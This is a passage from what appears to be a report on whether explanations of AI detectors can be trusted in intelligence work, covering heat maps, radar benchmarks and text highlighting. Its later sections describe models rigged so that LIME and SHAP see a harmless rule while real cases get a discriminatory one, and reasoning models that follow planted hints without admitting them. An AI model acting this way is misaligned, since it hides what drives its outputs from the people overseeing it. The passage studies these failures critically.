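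The table's figures also hold only if the test cases are independent and resemble the launchers that the detector will face. Twenty photographs of one launcher are closer to one case than to 20. Rarer events provide even fewer cases, and a model with three past attacks to learn from has no meaningful track record. Blanchard and Taddeo found that commentators were generally pessimistic about using AI to predict events below the level of whole populations, and disagreed over whether it could predict terrorist attacks at all.

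A detector's performance can also change with conditions. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' best diagnosis. This disagreement does not prove the system was wrong, but its American record did not establish how well it would perform elsewhere. Similarly, validating a detector on launchers in the desert does not establish how well it will find them in a snowy forest.

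Deception is worse, because an adversary chooses which cases the detector will see. Suppose the detector finds 90% of launchers on concrete pads but only 10% of those under trees. An army with 100 launchers on pads learns this and moves 60 of them into the woods. The detector now finds 36 on pads and 6 under trees, so its recall drops from 90% to 42%, while the agency's test results still show 90%. Testing on more images of launchers on pads would only make the agency more confident in the wrong figure.

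A faithful global explanation would show analysts that the detector relied on pads, so they could predict the failure before it happened. Testers could find the same weakness by photographing launchers without pads, but only if they thought to try that. The case for explanations is therefore strongest where confirmed examples are scarce and somebody is trying to hide, which is also where it is hardest to check that an explanation is faithful.

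### When corroboration does the job better

An explanation that does not match what drove an output gives no added reason to believe that output. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) similarly argues that models with explanations can be just as opaque in use as models without them. An unfaithful explanation can still help if it looks different for right and wrong outputs, like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. It then serves as a second detector and needs its own validation.

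Gathering independent evidence may be more useful than explaining the detector. In the launcher example, 90 of the 1,090 alarms were right. If a radar satellite checked each location and confirmed 80% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 72 launchers and about 50 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 8% to 59% without the analyst learning anything about how the detector works. The drawback is that radar would fail to confirm the other 18 launchers.

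If the radar were replaced by a second image model that learned from the same photographs and also responds to pads, that model might confirm 80% of the true alarms and 60% of the false ones. That would leave 72 launchers among some 672 alarms, a precision of only 11%. An analyst who treated the two models as independent evidence would be badly overconfident. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models reduce the diversity of views that lets people notice what those models miss. Knowing what each model responds to would help an analyst judge whether the models are independent, but counting how often they make the same mistakes on known cases would help more directly.

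Lange argues that a user should by default defer to a system with a proven advantage over people, but should withhold deference on any of four grounds: the question falls outside the area where the system was validated, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system reaches a different answer, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. He expects few current systems to earn this default. Most of these conditions require knowledge of a model's record, not its inner workings, which is consistent with the argument in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) for training analysts to use such outputs well without training them to build models. The last ground is harder to assess. An analyst can tell that an imagery detector did not use last night's intercepts, but if a forecasting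 model took in thousands of reports, an analyst who adjusts its forecast because of one of them may be counting that report twice. A list of the model's inputs would show whether it had the report, but not how much weight the report received.

### A requirement that rises with the use

Many people who accept parts of both arguments conclude that the requirement should depend on what the agency does with the detection. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, but an operator checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing more happens. If the same system is part of an autonomous weapon, the same error may kill someone before anyone can stop it. In medicine, the review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly argues that the case against black boxes that act autonomously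 is compelling but does not extend to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

For intelligence, a graded rule might look like this:

| Use of the detection | What would justify it | Explanation of the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue to look again | Error rates that make the search worthwhile, and spot checks of what the model passed over | No, if the analyst can inspect the item |
| One strand of evidence | Validation in similar conditions, and records showing that the other strands are independent | Useful if the strands might share a flaw |
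| Sole basis of a judgment | Many confirmed cases in the same conditions, which agencies rarely have | Yes, unless the report presents the output as a model's estimate |
| Action against a person | Independent confirmation and an official who answers for the decision | Yes, in a form that the person or an overseer can contest |

Simple decision theory supports part of this. Let *p* be the probability that a detection is right, *L* the harm of acting on a false one and *M* the harm of ignoring a true one. Acting is better when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *M*). If missing a launcher is 1,000 times worse than wasting a few minutes on a second look, an alarm with a 0.1% chance of being right is worth checking. If bombing an innocent driver is 19 times worse than letting a launcher go, a strike requires a probability above 95%. The February 2022 volume of the *State of AI Ethics Report* summarises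 a paper on medical AI that makes a similar distinction, arguing that doctors may believe a reliable system's recommendation but should not follow it blindly.

This reasoning shows why higher stakes require a higher probability, but not why they require an explanation. That takes a further premise, which could be practical or moral. The practical one is that validation on 20 known launchers cannot support a claim of 95% certainty, so the agency needs something more, although corroboration would do as well as an explanation. The moral one is that people subjected to force or detention are owed a reason that they, or someone acting for them, can dispute. If an identity-matching system is right 99% of the time and border officers act on 10,000 of its matches, they will stop about 100 people who were wrongly matched. The system's accuracy gives none of them a way to show that their match was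 wrong.

Grading by use has a practical weakness, because a cue in one office can become a finding in the next once someone drops the caveat. In the 2026 essay *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. A filter that selects 50 intercepts out of a million is officially only a cue, but its exclusions are usually final. A graded rule would therefore need a label that stays with each detection and records what it may support, as well as regular sampling of the discarded material. It should also test the analyst and the model together, since the customer receives their combined output. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating that joint performance as one more indicator of reliability.

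How strict the lower rows of the table should be depends partly on whether explanations are faithful and whether they help analysts catch errors. Establishing either takes experiments rather than argument, but experiments can't settle whether the wrongly stopped traveller is owed a reason even when giving one would not make the system more accurate.

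## Tests of heat maps on image detectors

For an imagery analyst, the most natural explanation of a detection is a heat map. Researchers have mostly judged such maps by eye. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) cites a review of about 200 publications on explaining models of satellite and aerial imagery, only 16 of which measured the quality of the explanations. Looking at a map tests its plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers change the model or the image and check whether the map changes as it should. Experiments with people, including one in which analysts worked with satellite images, test whether an analyst decides better with a map.

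### How the main methods work

The simplest method is occlusion, which covers part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. If a tile showing a launcher on a concrete pad scores 0.9, but only 0.3 with the pad covered and 0.5 with the launcher covered, the pad gets a credit of 0.6 and the launcher 0.4. In practice, software slides a square across the image and gives each pixel the average fall in score from the positions where the square covered it.

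Other methods hide several parts of the image at once. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random parts many times and credits the pixels that tend to be visible when the score is high. LIME divides the image into patches, hides random combinations of them and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, using the weights as the explanation.

These methods work on any black-box model, but they need many runs of the model. Occlusion with 16-pixel squares takes 262,144 runs on an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) timed several methods on a microscope slide from a set in which every slide has more than a billion pixels, and RISE took nearly 11 hours.

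Gradient methods are faster but need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how quickly the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. It can mislead when the score has levelled off. If a launcher already scores 0.99, dimming any one pixel barely matters, so the vehicle may get almost no credit. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline, often an all-black image, and turning it into the real image in small steps, adding up the gradients along the way:

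credit of pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

Here *x* is the real image, *b* is the baseline, *S* is the score, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The credits add up to the difference between the real image's score and the baseline's. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the real image gets no credit, however much the model relies on it.

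Grad-CAM makes a heat map from the internal values of a convolutional network, the usual kind of image model. The network's later layers turn the image into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to its cells, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. Each grid may have only 7 by 7 cells, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a small launcher may fill only part of one.

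Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The credit of feature *j* is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the features could arrive:

*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*) ]

The sum runs over every set *J* of the other features, *d* is the number of features, and *v*(*J*) is the score when only the features in *J* are present. In the launcher tile, feature A is the pad and feature B is the vehicle. The score is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0.9 with both.

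| Order of arrival | A (pad) adds | B (vehicle) adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The credits add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But removing the pad would lower the score by 0.6, not its credit of 0.5, and removing the vehicle would lower it by 0.4, not its credit of 0.3. Shapley values divide the effect of the two appearing together between them, so they do not directly show the analyst what would happen without the pad. With 20 patches there are more than a million sets to try, so SHAP, a popular software package, estimates the values from a sample. It also needs a definition of "absent", and usually substitutes values from other examples.

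### Boxes and radar images

Most of these methods were designed for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A detector also draws boxes, so an analyst may ask why the model reported a launcher and why it put the box there. According to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), LIME and RISE mainly address the label and cannot explain the location. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues adapted RISE to detectors as D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). D-RISE makes a separate map for each box. It hides random parts of the image, compares the detector's new boxes with the original one in position and label, and gives higher scores to the parts whose presence preserves a similar box. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), a detector drew two boxes on a scan with one nodule, and only D-RISE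 explained the correct and incorrect boxes separately.

Grad-CAM has more trouble when an image contains several objects, because it averages gradients over the whole image. Klotz and colleagues describe a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM marked only one. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the other four had not affected the detector's output.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images from reflected radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud, but people cannot easily judge whether a highlighted patch in such an image makes sense. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright reflections beside a dark shadow. The shadow shows the vehicle's outline, though it may look like empty ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) cites an experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which shadows alone were enough for 77% accuracy on ten types of vehicle.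 Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the darkest parts of those shadows almost no credit.

Judging radar maps by how neatly they cover the target is risky for the same reason. In *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), Grad-CAM produced blurry maps that sometimes marked the background, while a new method's maps covered ships and tankers almost completely. The paper suggests that the physics of radar made Grad-CAM's maps inaccurate. But if the network was using the background, Grad-CAM's maps were right and the neater ones were misleading. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) bases its explanations on scattering centres, the points on a target that reflect radar strongly, instead of pixels. A radar expert can check these points against the shape of the vehicle.

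### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting heat maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

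Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals, gave nearly the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative credits no longer matched the original. An analyst who saw only the outline would have had no reason to suspect that the network was broken.

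The test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method works, since a map may change with the weights and still mark the wrong thing. Results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test that used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied the test to three object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) and found that the result depended more on the detector than on the method. Guided backpropagation scored 7 points on one detector, 5 on another and 1 on the third. They scored only 15 detections, by eye, so the exact ranking means little, but an agency would be unwise to assume that a method that passed on someone else's detector will pass on its own.

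*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a more recent comparison, also measured how convincing heat maps look separately from how faithful they are to the model. It scored maps of 752 photographs on two networks. Guided backpropagation's brightest point fell on the object 89% and 87% of the time, but its fidelity score was only 0.022 on both networks. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the object about 95% of the time, and its fidelity scores were 0.175 and 0.128. Maps from both methods would probably have impressed a viewer, despite the difference in fidelity.

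### Scores on satellite images

Klotz and colleagues tested five heat-map methods on three collections of satellite images, using 1,024 test images from each. The models labelled land cover, such as forest or farmland. One faithfulness measure checks whether removing the pixels marked as most important lowers the model's score the most. Averaged over the three collections, occlusion scored 0.73, Grad-CAM 0.71 and LIME 0.60, against 0.40 for a random map. On a measure that removes whole segments in order of importance, the best methods averaged 0.61 and the random map 0.47. The maps contain some information about the model, but a good deal less than their crisp appearance suggests.

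The measures used to test heat maps are not very reliable themselves. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field with a black rectangle, the model's score for farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The remaining farmland was enough to support the label, and a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training images, so the model's response to it may mean little. Faithfulness measures remove pixels in much the same way, so they have the same problem. The two faithfulness measures scored 0.56 and 0.60 for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing pixels with an average value instead of black, and removing the least important segments first, raised one measure's reliability from 0.61 to 0.75 on one collection.

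A launcher is smaller than a field and has few substitutes nearby, so covering it should lower the score more clearly. But uniform terrain remains difficult. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) found maps of deserts much harder to interpret than maps of rainforest, where rivers and water edges stood out.

Many studies instead measure whether the map falls on the object. *Det-LIME* (2026), which adapts LIME to detectors of marine mammals, checks among other things whether the brightest pixel lies inside the object's box. A faithful map would fail this check if the detector relied on concrete pads rather than the object itself. Maps that don't depend on the model can score well on such checks. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tested explanations of models that spot AI-made pictures, an edge map hit the target region 65.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for occlusion. Danese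 and colleagues found that, on crops of tissue images, a central blob located tumours better than occlusion, RISE or LIME. The vehicles in the best-known radar collection all sit in the centre of their images, so the same blob would mark every one of them, whatever the model relied on.

### When the background gives the answer away

That radar collection, MSTAR, has been the main benchmark for recognising military vehicles for more than 25 years, and networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection that was meant to be harder and has 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes, accuracy with the vehicle removed was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

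These figures show that the background contains enough information to help identify the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image uses it, because Shaya trained separate networks on the blanked images. Testing networks on new scenes provides better evidence. Networks trained on images from two simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Networks given only the vehicle scored 30.8% there, so the background had lowered accuracy. In an earlier test by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, removing the background cut a trained network's accuracy on MSTAR from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored when they hid the vehicle. Some of that fall may have occurred because blanked images look unlike the training images, as with the black rectangle on the field.

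Larger models have not removed the problem. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, was as accurate as the ordinary network on whole images. With the vehicle removed, it was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than that network, which suggests that it was better at using the ground to identify the vehicle. The test on whole images could not have shown this. An agency whose only photographs of a foreign launcher come from one base faces the same risk, since its detector may learn to recognize the gravel at that base instead of the launcher.

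Background can be a useful clue. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that neighbouring buildings usually suffer similar damage, so a model that looks at the whole street does better on average but worse on buildings that differ from their neighbours. An intelligence analyst may be looking for one of these exceptions, such as a destroyed building on an intact street. Wakes can likewise help a detector find ships, but a detector that depends on them may miss a ship at anchor. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) therefore proposes weakening the wake in an image to see whether the detector still finds the ship, and checking whether wake-like water triggers a detection when there is no hull.

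### What the proofs rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that heat maps from two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, are not guaranteed to show whether a model depends on a feature such as a watermark or a pad. *Sensitivity* is the chance of catching a model that depends on the feature, and *specificity* is the chance of clearing one that does not. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, a total of 1. No rule based only on these maps can guarantee a higher total across all the models that a reasonably flexible network could represent. This is because the credit these methods assign to a feature also depends on how the model behaves at a baseline that may be far from the image in question. They can therefore assign a feature the same credit in two models, although one model responds to small changes in the feature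 and the other ignores them.

This is a worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and LIME all performed close to guessing. The researchers tested individual pixels in small pictures, so the result may understate how well a map that marks a whole vehicle would perform.

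The paper recommends testing directly whether a model responds to a feature by changing the feature and running the model again. For a ten-pixel watermark, under an assumption about how sharply the model's score can change, about 20,000 runs would identify over 90% of the models that respond to the watermark and falsely flag none. By the same formula, a single pixel requires only five runs.

Two other results limit what a single explanation can establish. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that if a model may be arbitrarily complex, its gradient at one point gives no information about how it will treat other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the score changes slowly and smoothly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated,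 no ranking of their overall importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains it, and complete. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Both results concern tabular data, not images, but launchers and pads also tend to occur together. One detector could therefore rely on the launcher and an equally accurate one on the pad, and routine retraining could change the explanation without changing the accuracy. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. The resulting ranking is stable, but it no longer explains the one model that raised the alarm.

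### Changing the map but not the output

Attackers can also change a map, and by 2018, as Adebayo and colleagues noted, two teams had published ways to do so. Ghorbani and colleagues made tiny changes to an image that moved the highlighted area without changing the label. Kindermans and colleagues shifted every pixel by a fixed amount and adjusted the network to cancel the shift. For example, if a score is twice a pixel's brightness, a brightness of 0.3 gives 0.6. Adding 0.5 to the brightness and subtracting 1 from the formula keeps the score at 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. But a map that multiplies the gradient by the brightness now gives the pixel a credit of 1.6 instead of 0.6, although nothing about the decision has changed.

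Later attacks altered the model instead of the image. Anders and colleagues retrained models to give the same outputs but whatever explanations the attacker chose. LIME and SHAP rely on artificial inputs, so Slack and colleagues built models that apply a harmless rule to those inputs and a discriminatory one to real cases. Günther and colleagues cite both attacks among the reasons for caution, and add that outsiders find it hard to audit explanations afterwards.

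An agency that buys a detector from a contractor should take the risk of manipulated heat maps seriously, because the contractor has an interest in maps that highlight vehicles. Covering the launch pad with a black square may not reveal the manipulation, since the model could treat such images differently. The manipulation would be harder to hide in tests that use real photographs of empty pads and of launchers parked elsewhere.

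### Debugging a detector and judging one alarm

Heat maps have still helped developers find real faults. Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that was 97.6% accurate on MSTAR, and the maps indicated that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. The experiments with blanked images support this finding. Maps can also expose tampering. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), attackers fooled radar classifiers by adding false reflections to the images. Maps of the 50 most influential pixels covered 55% to 91% of these reflections, depending on the attack and the classifier, while maps of only 10 pixels covered 24% to 74%.

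A developer can use heat maps that are often wrong, because a map only has to suggest something to test. If several maps highlight pads, the developer can collect images of launchers without pads, measure the change in recall and retrain. *ContextShift* (2026) found that varying the backgrounds during training improved detection. Günther and colleagues likewise think that uninformative explanations may not matter much for debugging, but do matter where safety or legal rights are at stake.

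Heat maps are less useful when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted clues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The maps revealed the tag to someone who already suspected it and had images containing it to examine. They were less effective for a blurred background, and sometimes suggested that a sound model relied on a clue it did not use. The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about the planted clues, participants could not identify the faulty models with any of the explanations. Heat maps did not help even with a warning, but a method that tests for a named concept did when the clue was visible. *Explainer Divergence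 Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown clues.

An analyst with a single alarm is in a weaker position than the developer, because the analyst usually has no known answer to compare with and no chance to retrain the detector. Even if a faithful map highlights the vehicle, the vehicle could still be a crane or a decoy. If the map highlights the pad instead, the alarm is suspect, but an analyst who discarded every such alarm would also miss real launchers parked on pads.

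A heat map can still help an analyst find a small object in a large tile, though the detector's box already does much of that. The agency would have to validate the map as well as the detector before anyone used the map as evidence that a particular alarm is right. Prototype models are meant to give the analyst more information by showing stored examples that the highlighted part resembles.

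## Tests of highlighted passages and stated reasons in text analysis

An imagery analyst can see a whole tile at a glance, including the areas the heat map doesn't mark. Reading takes longer, so agencies use triage systems to choose which texts analysts see first. These systems score and rank reports and intercepted messages by relevance, and mark the words that led to each score. An analyst with a long queue will be tempted to read only the marked words.

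Suppose an agency wants to find messages about missile movements, and its model scores this one 0.90: "My mother is still ill. The long trucks leave the depot on Thursday night. Tell Karim to bring the papers." The system highlights the second sentence as its rationale. This rationale is plausible, but its plausibility does not show that the sentence produced the score.

### Three ways to mark a text

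Attribution methods work on words much as they do on images. LIME, for example, hides random sets of words instead of image patches. Someone must then decide how many words to highlight. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that this number is hard to choose and that test scores can't be compared across datasets when it varies.

Attention weights come from inside the model. Many text models contain a layer that takes a weighted average of the words' internal representations:

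output = Σ *αᵢhᵢ*

Here *hᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents word *i*, and *αᵢ* is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and software can shade the words with the largest weights with almost no extra computation. However, earlier layers have already mixed information from neighbouring words into each *hᵢ*, so a large weight on "Thursday" may reflect information about the trucks.

The remaining approach builds the rationale into the model. An extractor picks a passage, and a separate classifier receives only that passage. Researchers often call these models inherently faithful because it is clear which words the classifier used. That guarantee is useful, but it does not cover why the extractor chose the passage or how the classifier derived its label from it. Because the extractor has read the whole message, its choice can also carry information that the words in the passage do not.

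### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of English text in which people had marked the evidence for each label. They also defined two tests of faithfulness that researchers still commonly use. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the marked passage is deleted from the message. Sufficiency is the fall when the model sees nothing but the marked passage. In the example, the message scores 0.35 without the sentence about the trucks, and that sentence alone scores 0.86:

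comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model relied on the passage. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, because that means the passage was nearly enough by itself to produce the score. Both figures need to be compared with results for randomly chosen passages. If deleting any sentence of that length cut the score to 0.40, a comprehensiveness of 0.55 would be unimpressive.

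The tests can disagree. Suppose that another message also scores 0.90, and two methods mark different passages in it:

| Marked passage | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the depot | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| One of two mentions of missiles | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The depot scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting one mention of missiles changes little while the other remains, but the missiles score higher on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible for these two tests and a third, and conclude that the choice of test is not neutral. That choice must depend on what the explanation is for. An analyst who will read only the marked words needs high sufficiency, while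 an inspector checking whether a reference to someone's religion raised the score is more interested in how the score changes when that reference is deleted.

Deleting words also produces odd text, which can distort the new score as black rectangles did on satellite images. According to *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), softer versions of both tests, which weaken words instead of deleting them, have proved more robust.

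### The dispute over attention

In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. For example, if two words both have the value 2 after the earlier layers have mixed them, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The darker highlighting would move from the first word to the second, but the score would stay the same.

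Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how one defines explanation. They could also find alternative weights that preserved the predictions, but these did badly on a diagnostic test that reused the frozen weights. The weights a model learns are therefore not arbitrary, even if others would have given the same output. This supports using attention as a source of clues about a model, but gives less support for using it to show an analyst which words put a particular message at the top of the list.

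ERASER let researchers compare attention with other methods on the same models. Its results for film reviews, which the model had to label positive or negative, were:

| Source of marks | Agreement with people's marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

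DeYoung and colleagues averaged the two faithfulness scores over highlights covering 1% to 50% of the text. Attention's highlights matched people's most closely, but attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods compared with random highlighting. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, though its highlights matched people's hardly better than random ones did. On a dataset of factual claims to be checked against sources, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's score by 0.037, compared with 0.034 for deleting random words. An agency that chose its highlighting method by asking analysts which highlights looked right could easily have chosen a less faithful one.

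Later work has not produced an agreed measure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that explanations that score best on another test, the share of important words that must be deleted to flip the label, may score worst on sufficiency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. An agency can still use the tests to reject highlights that do no better than random ones on its own documents.

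### Intercepts are harder than film reviews

ERASER's collections include film reviews, Wikipedia passages and reports of medical trials. An intercept, by contrast, may reach the model only after software has transcribed and translated it. Both tests start from the text the model received, so they cannot detect errors in those earlier steps. If the speaker said "lawn trucks" and the software wrote "long trucks", comprehensiveness would still be 0.55 and sufficiency 0.04. The marked words would faithfully show what the score was based on, even though the speaker did not say "long". To catch the error, the analyst needs a link from the marked words to the moment in the recording, which is a matter of traceability.

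Translation raises the same problem. It adds another if the model processes the original language and the analyst reads English, because software then has to map the highlights onto the translation, where one original word may correspond to several scattered words. The analyst can therefore see the wrong word highlighted even when the method identified the right one in the original.

When people speak in code, a highlight may look absurd even if it correctly shows what the model relied on. For example, a model may have learned from earlier cases that members of a group say "wedding" when they mean an attack. If it highlights "wedding" in "The wedding is on Thursday", an analyst new to the group might dismiss the alarm. Replacing "wedding" with "birthday" and running the model again would show whether the word affected the model's output, but not whether the wedding is real. If the model also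 uses the callers' numbers or the hour of the call, highlighted words won't show that.

Many messages can be understood only in context. "Yes, same place" may be very important to someone who has read the previous message, but a model that scores messages singly will miss it. If the model reads the whole conversation, a useful rationale has to span several messages, which extract-then-classify models may handle badly. *Why do you think that?* (2020) tested a model that classifies from a single sentence, trained without human marks. It scored 90.1 out of 100 on checking factual claims, where one sentence is often enough, but only 53.3 on film reviews. Earlier models of this kind that could pick words from anywhere in the text scored about 92 on film reviews. The evidence in a long conversation is probably spread out, as it is in a review.

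### What a reader of highlights misses

A highlight that accurately shows what the model used also draws attention away from what the model overlooked. Suppose the message about the trucks had continued, "It is only for the parade, like last year." If the model ignores that sentence, a faithful method will leave it unmarked, and the rationale can still pass both tests. An analyst who reads only the marked passages will then make the same mistake as the model.

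The passages people mark can have a similar gap. DeYoung and colleagues note that human rationales are generally sufficient for a judgment but need not include all the evidence, so they commissioned new, exhaustive marks for several collections. A triage model trained on ordinary marks learns to highlight only enough evidence for a judgment. That is reasonable for deciding what to read next, but somebody has to read the whole message and the messages around it before it is used to support a judgment.

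An agency could measure how often highlighting leads analysts to miss important text by giving them some messages in which an unmarked sentence reverses the meaning of the marked one, and counting how often they notice. The deletion tests cannot measure this because they test only the model.

### Reasons in a model's own words

Large language models can rank a message and write a reason for the ranking. Some write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that comes before the answer, and many will give a reason afterwards on request. The same opaque process produces both kinds of text and the ranking itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether such text reflects genuine introspection, and adds that a model may change both its answer and its explanation when it gets the same question twice.

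One way to test a model's stated reasoning is to plant an influence on its answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size did not predict it.

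Models acknowledged a hint from a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. An intelligence analyst could introduce hints like the last two by mentioning in a request that the division chief thinks the trucks are part of an exercise, or by pasting in the model's assessment from the week before. These results suggest that either could shift the new assessment without appearing in the reasons for it.

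The exact percentages are uncertain. Young's main figures rely on another language model as judge, and a different procedure put the overall rate at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's study but in 39% in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints. A rate measured on someone else's prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will disclose an influence in an agency's own work.

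In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. An agency that stores only the final answer and the explanation in it would lose most of these mentions.

A model's stated reasons can also be misleading when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that the framing of a question often made leading models lean towards one answer, which they then justified without mentioning that leaning.

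### Whether the written steps do any work

Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by altering it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an immediate answer. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after twenty, the model had probably reached it before writing the other eighteen. Those sentences might still describe the reasons for the answer correctly, but they did not help produce it.

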